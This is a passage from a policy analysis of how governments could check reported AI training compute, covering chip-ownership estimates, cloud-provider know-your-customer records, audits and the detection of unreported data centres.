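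Using this method, Epoch AI calculates from its ownership data that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% figure is less certain than it looks, since Epoch AI's newsletter put the share at "about two-thirds", up from around 60%. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents (90% range 4.25 million to 5.85 million), roughly a quarter of the world total. Meta has about a tenth.

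CoreWeave, the next owner down, is easier to count because it does little besides rent out AI chips and, as a publicly traded company, has to disclose a good deal. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the added power by the added chips gives 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its megawatts, so Epoch AI used the wattage per chip, adjusted for newer chips, to estimate the number of chips. Its estimate is 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of only 811,000 to 866,000, including some that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed.

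### A short ledger, with gaps

Because few companies design the chips, American officials could get a record of most of the computing power in the world by asking Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon what they had delivered in the past two years, to whom and when. Broadcom is on the list because it does the detailed design of Google's TPUs, orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google.

However, the buyer in such a ledger is often not the final owner. Nvidia sells much of its hardware to companies that assemble servers, such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the finished machines on. Nvidia states in its annual report that its figures for these indirect customers are estimates, based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. Around a fifth of its revenue in the latest year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, presumably in large part from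 Foxconn, another server maker. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue came from hardware that ended up with customers in the United States and Europe. Because even Nvidia has to infer who has these chips, an official would need the assemblers' records as well. Smugglers also take some chips to China at this stage, and those chips disappear from the record.

Another gap concerns chips that a company designs and keeps for itself. TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. A ledger that covered only companies selling chips on the open market would miss most of what Google, the world's largest owner of compute, has. To close this gap, the ledger should also cover the firms that Google pays to produce the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third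 fiscal quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Meta has also installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, which Epoch AI's estimate of what Meta owns leaves out.

The official also can't credit every TPU to Google, although that was accurate until the end of 2025. Anthropic, which had previously rented TPUs from Google, placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive about 600,000 TPUs during 2026, between 10% and 20% of the year's production.

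Delivered chips can also wait weeks or months for installation. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the usual delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. An official interested in past runs should count only the chips that were running, but chips in storage also matter for runs that could happen next quarter.

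The last gap is rental, which changes who uses a chip without a sale. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, and OpenAI, which owns no stake, trains models there. Officials relying on the cluster reports required by the 2023 US executive order would have found Oracle, and perhaps Crusoe, before OpenAI.

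Some arrangements are more complicated. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had by then taken over the developer xAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, while Google rents other chips to Anthropic. Even a perfect record of sales would list xAI as the buyer of Colossus 1 and would not show that a competitor now uses it. Only the provider's own customer records would show that.

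### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so an official who listed only chip owners would miss two of the most important developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table divides 32,500 by each middle estimate.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share needed for one large run in 90 days |
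|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.3% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5.3% |

The evidence behind these rows varies greatly in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI uses the power each type of chip draws and assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first result.

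The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison, so Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate. Anthropic's reported spending suggests a lower figure. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic paid only about 42% as much for compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the difference. Some physical evidence comes from a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

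Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are harder, because each belongs to a company that also uses AI chips for search, advertising or outside customers. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with everything Google owns and takes off the chips that were not yet running, which leaves about 69%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that around half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI then assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, for business customers using its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half:

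DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's compute = 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The 35% and the 57% are mostly guesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It calls its estimate of the Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's chips "vibe-sy". An official could replace both guesses with actual figures by asking each company one question. The range for DeepMind, now 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, would then be much narrower.

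SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its sites. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about when part of Colossus 2 was switched on and how much cloud capacity the company rented. Epoch AI's documentation gives a middle estimate of 635,000, slightly higher than the one in the table.

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Use is therefore much less concentrated than ownership, since five companies owned 71%. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, image and video generators, openly available language models and much else. The situation has since changed. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with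 a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

A table of five developers also leaves out others that could use enough chips, because anyone with the money can rent them. Renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each costs about $140 million. SpaceX's contract with Google works out at about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the same run would cost about $316 million. Several companies outside the table can afford that. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. If it pays the same rate as Google, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, more than a large run needs. Reflection AI would not appear on a list of major chip owners, and an official listing leading developers might overlook it too.

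### What the other 29% amounts to

Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, but an official who watches those five cannot assume that most of the problem is under control. A rough calculation shows why. The figures are illustrative, not an estimate of actual runs.

If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the total is 20 million. The 29% outside the five hyperscalers is then 5.8 million, and

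5,800,000 ÷ 32,500 ≈ 180

so the chips that the five do not own could carry out about 180 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. Counting only the 16 million that were probably running brings this down to about 140. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which takes a tenth as many chips, the full 5.8 million could do nearly 1,800.

These numbers are upper limits, because a large run needs chips joined by fast networks, and much of the 29% sits in clusters that are too small or are busy with other work. Much of it also belongs to owners an official could easily name. Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million, CoreWeave has 852,000, SpaceX had about 550,000 in its two Colossus data centres, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000. Subtracting these leaves about 3.3 million. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia alone give a similar number, since it assigns roughly a quarter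 of Nvidia's 13 million to owners it does not list individually.

The 3.3 million limits how long the official's list could get. An owner needs 32,500 chips to carry out a 90-day run alone, so at most about 100 further owners could do so. The true number is probably much smaller. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 average fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each. Some would be on the list, and others would fall just short unless they trained for longer or rented more chips.

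Some of the rest is in projects that governments outside the United States have promoted to build their own AI capacity, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and the customers were mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Bogaart and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Such records can confirm a country's total, but they are less useful for showing which company there has the chips.

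A high market share therefore does not make reporting complete. Completeness depends on whether the computing power outside the official's view is enough for a reportable run. One large run takes 0.16% of 20 million H100-equivalents. To be sure from ownership alone that nobody else could carry one out, the official would have to account for 99.84% of the world's chips, and no estimate of market share is nearly that precise.

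The comparison can also get worse while concentration rises, because the amount of compute outside the largest companies can grow even as their share increases. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of the year. Even if 37% of that was outside the five hyperscalers, as in early 2024, everyone else held about 2.5 million. A year later, the hyperscalers' share was higher, but everyone else held more than twice as much compute as before.

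It has almost certainly grown again. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction in July 2026, together holding about 12 million H100-equivalents. That was roughly 27% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. This total is only a rough guide, because some of the 12 million may not have been running yet, but 29% of it would be nearly 13 million, enough for almost 400 large runs at once.

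For an official with limited staff, finding out whether an obscure cloud company has 20,000 chips or 40,000 is more useful than getting a better figure for Google's fleet, because Google belongs on the list at either end of the range of estimates.

### Two per cent of a fleet

Even the companies that are certain to be on the list present a difficulty, because each has far more chips than one run requires. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents serve as a second illustration. If all of them could work on one job at 40% utilisation, they would perform

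1,743,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s

and pass 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. OpenAI could not really do this, since its chips are in many places and about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference. It could much more easily set aside 32,500 of them for 90 days, which is less than 2% of the fleet.

OpenAI's chip count is therefore almost no help in working out how many large runs it has carried out. The same fleet could carry out one run a quarter or a dozen. Counting only the half that OpenAI uses for research and development does not narrow it down much, because a large run would take about 4% of that half. Epoch AI also found that most of this compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

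An official also could not find the missing run by adding up the chips that OpenAI's reported work would need and looking for a surplus. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips OpenAI has is 934,000 H100-equivalents wide, about 29 times what one large run takes. Exact figures from OpenAI's cloud providers would remove most of that uncertainty, but the official would still have to know how the chips were being used to within 2%.

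## Checking a reported run against the cloud provider's records

An official can use chip counts to decide which developers belong on the list, but cannot confirm what a developer reports about a particular run without other figures for that run. The developer can supply some of these, but figures from the owner of the chips are better if the owner is a different company.

### Two estimates from one developer

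The cheapest check uses the two formulas for training compute. The official asks the developer for one estimate from parameters and tokens and another from chips and time, and compares them. Meta's Llama 3.1 makes a good test case because Meta has published the figures for both. Its parameters and tokens give the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP worked out earlier. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, and with 3,600 seconds in an hour, that gives

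30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher, which is no cause for suspicion. It assumes 40% utilisation, and the two estimates would agree at about 35%. The simple formula also leaves out some of the computation for long passages. Hardware failures probably explain little of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

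The same study treats a gap of up to a factor of two as normal, and a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. Both limits look generous for a notification. The factor of two comes from outsiders who had to guess some of the inputs, whereas a developer has all of them. The European Commission also expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Two estimates that meet that standard can differ by at most a factor of 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7), so if a developer's own figures differ twofold, at least one is outside the margin.

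An official who waits for a tenfold gap between the hardware and parameter estimates before asking questions would wait for too large a gap. The largest run in Epoch AI's records took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only five times the American threshold. Its developer could have submitted a true hardware estimate and a parameter estimate just below the threshold, and the two would have differed by less than a factor of six. An official would do better to ask for the inputs behind both estimates whenever they differ by more than a factor of about 1.9.

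The more basic weakness is that both estimates come from the developer. A developer that uses 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 91 million H100-hours. To declare only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, it can report those hours truthfully, claim a utilisation of 25%, and understate its training tokens by 38%. Both formulas then give roughly the declared figure, and 25% is within the usual range of 20% to 60%, so nothing looks wrong. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot expose this kind of fraud. To verify the run directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

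More detailed records would make a false report harder to sustain, but they are awkward to collect. Complete logs for every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster would be huge, and full of interruptions because a component fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the total running time and averages for utilisation and the number of chips taking part. A developer can easily supply these three figures, but it can also invent them more easily than millions of consistent log entries.

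An official can also estimate compute from energy use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, so the AI Office can ask for it. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so Llama 3.1's chips would have used up to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. Servers, networking and cooling add to that. At the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave's disclosures imply, the total would be 45.4 million kilowatt-hours. The official therefore has to know what the reported figure covers, since this alone can change the estimate of compute by a factor of two.

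Even an accurate energy figure mainly confirms the chip-hours, which the dishonest developer in the example reported truthfully. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how compute providers could help regulators, warn that power consumption does not rise in direct proportion to a chip's performance. An electricity bill might therefore not clearly distinguish a run at 25% utilisation from one at 40%.

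Once the model is finished, officials can also use its test results to estimate how much compute went into training it. Scaling laws connect compute to a model's error in predicting text, and that error helps to predict its scores on other tests. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold. The method needs no secret information, but a developer with unusually good algorithms will appear to have used more compute than it did, so an unexpectedly high score is only a reason to ask questions.

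### Borrowing from the banks

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has to track how many it supplied, and for how long, to bill the developer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government use these records. They model their proposal on the know-your-customer rules for banks. A bank must establish who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, monitor how they use their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government.

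Under the proposal, a compute provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keep a running total. The duty would begin at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million. Warnings at 50% and 80% of that amount would give the provider time to check the customer's registration, directors and owners, and to ask what the computing was for. If a customer reached the threshold before the checks were complete, the provider would cut off its access.

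Egan and Heim expected the burden to be small. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much.

As first proposed, the scheme would have required providers to keep records on every customer above the threshold, but to tell the government only about those that fitted a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs included links to a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, and requests for much more compute than current leading models needed. The scheme would therefore not have routinely checked developers' notifications, and an official who wanted to check one from an ordinary American developer would have had to ask for the records.

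The history of the banking rules suggests that reporting requirements need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Customers also learned to break up transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A developer could likewise avoid being reported by dividing its work among several cloud providers, if each counted only the work it handled. The proposed solution is for providers to pool their reports.

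The analogy is also weaker because a bank knows the exact size of each payment, which is what its reporting limit applies to, while a compute provider knows how much computing a customer bought in total but not necessarily how much went to the one training run that the limit applies to. However, banks have to watch enormous numbers of customers, which helps explain why American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme would cover perhaps a few dozen customers, so providers could look into each one much more thoroughly.

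### From a bill to a training run

To check a notification against a provider's records, the official has to work out from the records what kind of job the customer ran and how large it was. Heim and colleagues examine both questions, partly through six interviews with commercial providers. They find that providers already collect most of the useful data, because they need it for billing and maintenance.

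| Record | Do providers have it? | What it helps to show | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, payment data and internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | False identities |
| Billing data: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Whether a large run was possible, and the most compute it could have used | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements, such as power use and traffic between computers | Yes | The likely type of job and its approximate size | By changing how the job runs, probably at some cost in speed |
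| Chip measurements, such as how busy the cores and memory are | Some do | A closer estimate of type and size | The same way |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No | Which model the customer trained, and how | Does not apply, because providers normally cannot inspect them |

A provider can narrow its search considerably using billing data alone. Few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network, and those that do are much more likely than others to be training a large model. But the provider has to choose the minimum number of chips carefully. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, whereas the hardware formula gives about 38,000 on the same assumptions. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one that had completed a large run on 40,000.

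The provider can look at how the chips behave to tell training from other work. During pre-training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. Chips that serve a popular chatbot receive questions and send back answers over the internet all day.

Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, with encouraging but limited results. One set of classifiers, trained on measurements from over 3,000 jobs at MIT, identified which of ten model designs a job was using with 95% accuracy. Telling training from inference in a commercial data centre is a different task. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and none of the jobs came from a customer trying to hide something.

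Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. The mistakes look manageable if the provider questions flagged customers before accusing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider screens 400 big jobs a year, four of which are large training runs. At a 5% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 20 of the other 396, and it could question that many customers in a year. Heim and colleagues outline roughly this kind of process, in which the customer declares what it is doing, the provider's software tests the declaration, and staff follow up when the result is unclear.

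Post-training is harder to recognise than pre-training because a model's attempts during reinforcement learning involve the same kind of computation as inference. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably detect very large jobs, but their assessment covered pre-training and inference. As developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a classifier that looks for the steady pattern of pre-training will miss a growing share of the total.

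A cloud provider can measure how much computation a customer used more easily than it can tell what kind of computation it was. It can estimate the amount by multiplying the number of chips it supplied by their rated speed, the length of time it supplied them and an assumed utilisation rate. Counters on the chips that record how many instructions they have carried out allow a better estimate. Either estimate is only an upper bound on the size of any single run, because the customer may have divided its chips among several runs, small experiments and inference.

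The upper bound can be far higher than the compute used in the run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training it, because developers refine their designs as they go. A developer that honestly declares 8 × 10^25 FLOP might use between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^26 in total. The dishonest developer, whose run took 1.3 × 10^26, might use between 2.6 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26. If the provider reports a total of 3 × 10^26, the official cannot tell whether the developer is honest.

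If the upper bound on a customer's compute is below 10^26 FLOP, the customer cannot have completed a large run on that provider's chips. But this clears only small customers, whom the official has least need to check. The upper bound rules out very little for a developer with a fleet like OpenAI's, because one large run would take less than 2% of the fleet.

The provider's measurements of individual chips would be more useful than its totals. They could show that the chips in the disputed run were much busier than the declared 25%, although they also count some operations that contribute nothing to training. The official would then have evidence against the 25% figure, the one false number that made the chip-hours match the report.

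### The customer rule of January 2024

The United States came fairly close to requiring provider reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, combined two presidential orders. President Trump's January 2021 order called for American companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from using American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the rule would have required providers and their foreign resellers to have written programmes for identifying customers.

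Under the proposal described in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist, 2024), a provider that knew of such a training run would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the protection of the model's weights. The proposal left the exact technical conditions for the Secretary of Commerce to set later. The only numerical threshold Fist found in it was "at least tens of billions of parameters".

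Some of the information in a provider's report would come from the customer. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, point out that a provider can see heavy use of its computers but would probably have to ask the customer about safety testing or past security breaches. An official reading the report should therefore separate what the provider measured from what the customer told it. If the customer supplied the figure for expected compute, the provider's report would match the customer's notification even if both were false.

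The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group of mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centres, told the Commerce Department that the rule gave no workable standard for deciding which training runs to report. It asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would have protected providers from liability for what they could not know, but their reports would have lost most of their value as independent evidence.

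The coalition also disputed the department's estimate that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It cited a survey in which banks took between 31 and 210 days to review a customer, at a cost of $500 to $4,500. This is a strong objection to checking everyone who rents a server. It is much weaker for large training runs, since $4,500 is about 0.003% of the $140 million it would cost to rent the chips for one. The delay could matter more, because a 210-day review would take longer than most training runs. The provider would need to start the review when the customer placed the order.

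The coalition relied heavily on an earlier conclusion by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. That conclusion may not apply to large training runs, because a developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place for months, whereas a hacker can rent a few cheap servers under a false name and abandon them within days. However, Fist argues that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for shell companies and forged papers.

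The rule covered only foreign customers, which was its biggest limitation for checking notifications. Microsoft would not have had to report on OpenAI, nor Amazon on Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to extend record keeping to American customers at the frontier. This would have been legally difficult because the rule relied on an emergency-powers law aimed at foreign threats, and the coalition already doubted that the law could apply to dealings entirely among Americans.

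Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none appears to have been issued. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which had mandated reports on training runs, but he had not revoked his own 2021 order on customers' identities. The bureau's next major rule on cloud computing, in November 2026, requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

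In Europe, only the developer has a duty to notify. Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU could easily compel providers to report, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for usage data and submit it as proof. Honest developers might welcome this as a quick way to settle a question, but it would work only if officials treated a refusal as a reason to investigate, since a dishonest developer would not ask for the data.

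### When few companies keep the records

Reports from cloud providers are easier to organise when a few companies hold most of the market. When Allison and Triolo wrote, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the $180 billion world market for rented computing infrastructure. A government could therefore get reports covering most of the market from three companies, all American and experienced in answering legal demands for data.

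Having few providers also makes a customer's total easier to add up. An official who wanted to know how much computing power Anthropic was renting could begin with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. If Anthropic used 40 small providers instead, the official would need 40 sets of records in different formats, and would have to find any capacity that was counted twice because one provider had rented it from another. Some of this work remains even with a few large providers. SpaceX's records would list Google as the customer for the chips that Google rents, but would not show who was ultimately using them.

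The same concentration means that in many of the most important cases there is no outside cloud provider whose records could be checked. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of AI chips and train their own models on them. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the AI developers inside these three companies had about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents available to the five leading developers, or 52%. For most of that computing power, no outside company has billing records. For example, the two estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 agree well, but the parameter count, the number of tokens and the chip-hours all come from Meta.

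Google's cloud division could file a provider report on Google DeepMind. The division would have accurate data, but the managers of both ultimately answer to the same chief executive. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that provider data may be less valuable when the provider and developer are closely integrated or belong to the same company. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. Applying the rules to internal computing would ensure that a report exists, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

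A cloud provider may have a financial stake in the developer that rents from it. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic. A provider that reports a customer for concealing a run risks losing a large source of revenue and reducing the value of its own investment. But a company of Microsoft's size also has a great deal to lose from lying to the government, and many employees would have to go along with the lie. The conflict of interest is more likely to matter where the provider has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether an ambiguous job counts as training or whether to question a customer's explanation.

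Cloud providers often compete directly with their customers, as Fist notes, which creates a different problem. SpaceX rents an entire data centre to Anthropic while developing its own models, so it has little reason to protect Anthropic and might be glad to report it. But Anthropic has good reason to keep SpaceX from learning how it trains its models. The more providers have to report, the harder developers will resist, and the more they will want their own chips.

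Governments also depend on these companies. In 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An agency that relies on the same few suppliers may hesitate to fine them or suspend their services, particularly if no one else could take over the work. The contract is not evidence of leniency, but a reporting duty can go unenforced for years, as the one under the Bank Secrecy Act did for thirteen. Egan and Heim are also concerned that providers know far more about the technology than their regulators do. They advise the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry does not steer its own supervision.

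### Replacing the missing witness

An audit is the most direct substitute for an independent provider. Heim and colleagues observe that every provider must have internal systems that track the use and condition of its machines, and a company that trains its own models needs much the same information. Engineers rely on these records every day, which makes them harder to falsify than a figure prepared for the government. An auditor could compare the records with the notification, and then with chip purchases and electricity bills.

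The false utilisation figure would be an obvious place for an auditor to start. Developers watch utilisation closely because idle chips are expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the 91 million chip-hours in the example cost about $183 million. A run that really used 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would need only 56 million chip-hours and cost about $112 million. The developer is in effect claiming that it wasted $70 million. If that were true, the auditor would expect to find messages from worried staff and attempts to fix the problem.

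An auditor needs to understand large training clusters, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies involved or hope to. The auditor would also see valuable secrets. Some newer chips have protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that could eventually let a developer prove a particular fact about a job without revealing its code or data. This would also help a developer that rents from a competitor. Heim and colleagues say such detailed proofs need further development, so officials cannot rely on them yet.

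Legal liability gives a company a reason to be honest even if an audit is unlikely. A government could require a named executive to sign each notification, and could hold a company that is both developer and compute provider liable in both roles. Egan and Heim want providers of in-house computing to keep the same records as cloud companies, although they expected this to need new presidential authority. They also recommend substantial penalties for deliberate breaches. The penalty must be large compared with what the company gains by staying silent, and the American maximum of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act is plainly too small.

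Employees may be the best remaining source on a company that owns its chips, because a large run is very hard to hide from the people who carry it out. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Egan and Heim suggest going further by paying for tips, as the United States does for money laundering under a law Congress strengthened in 2022.

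Even an employee with strong whistleblower protection may not realise there is anything to report. The engineers know roughly how large the run was, but the company's lawyers handle the notification and the government keeps it confidential, so the company could file a false figure without any engineer noticing. Governments could close this gap with little effort by requiring the company to show each notification to the senior engineers who worked on the run. An engineer who knew that the chips had run at 40% utilisation would then see that the company had reported 25%.

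## Looking for large runs that nobody reported

When a developer carries out a large run without telling the government, officials have no notification to check and must first find the run. It may be at a hidden site, meaning a data centre the government does not know about, or at a known site, on chips that also do plenty of other work. Officials need quite different evidence in each case.

### How conspicuous a hidden site would be

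Electricity use is the best clue. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how much power each H100 needs. A server's rated draw comes to 1.28 kilowatts per chip once its other components count, and heavy jobs use about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt. Cooling adds about 60%, for a total of 1.6 kilowatts. The 32,500 H100s that can finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would therefore draw

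32,500 × 1.6 kilowatts = 52 megawatts

day and night for three months, as much as about 43,000 American homes.

A slower run needs less power. Parshall's example of a single large hidden site is a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. It needs fewer chips than a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP, despite doing ten times the computation, because it lasts eight times as long and Parshall counts the chips at their 8-bit speed. Two years is a sensible limit if an international agreement has slowed AI progress, as Parshall assumes. At today's pace, by the same calculation, no run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a developer that began later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Completing 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 21,000 H100s and 34 megawatts, or half the chips and power with 8-bit training.

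All these sites are above 10 megawatts, the size at which Parshall considers a data centre readily detectable from space. The evidence for that figure is thin. It comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, which relies on one image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

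Detection probably gets harder below about 10 megawatts, though, because the cooling equipment stands out less. A 10-megawatt site gets rid of its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 kilowatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. A 90-day run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.2 megawatts, so officials enforcing that threshold could not count on satellite images to reveal a hidden site.

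Better chips will gradually cause the same problem at 10^26 FLOP. The 52-megawatt run would need only about 30 megawatts on the most efficient servers in Parshall's comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, the 52-megawatt run will need less than 10 megawatts in about three and a half years. Frontier runs will become more conspicuous, however. If their compute grows fivefold a year, the power they need will still roughly triple each year.

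### Satellite images and sales records

Epoch AI, a private group, has found AI data centres using satellite images that anyone can buy. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and building permits. They then search the images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories. When they learned that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

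The public directory, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, listed 75 sites in August 2026. By December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably missing because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is secret. They warn that the database lacks many data centres below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 52-megawatt site is in that size range.

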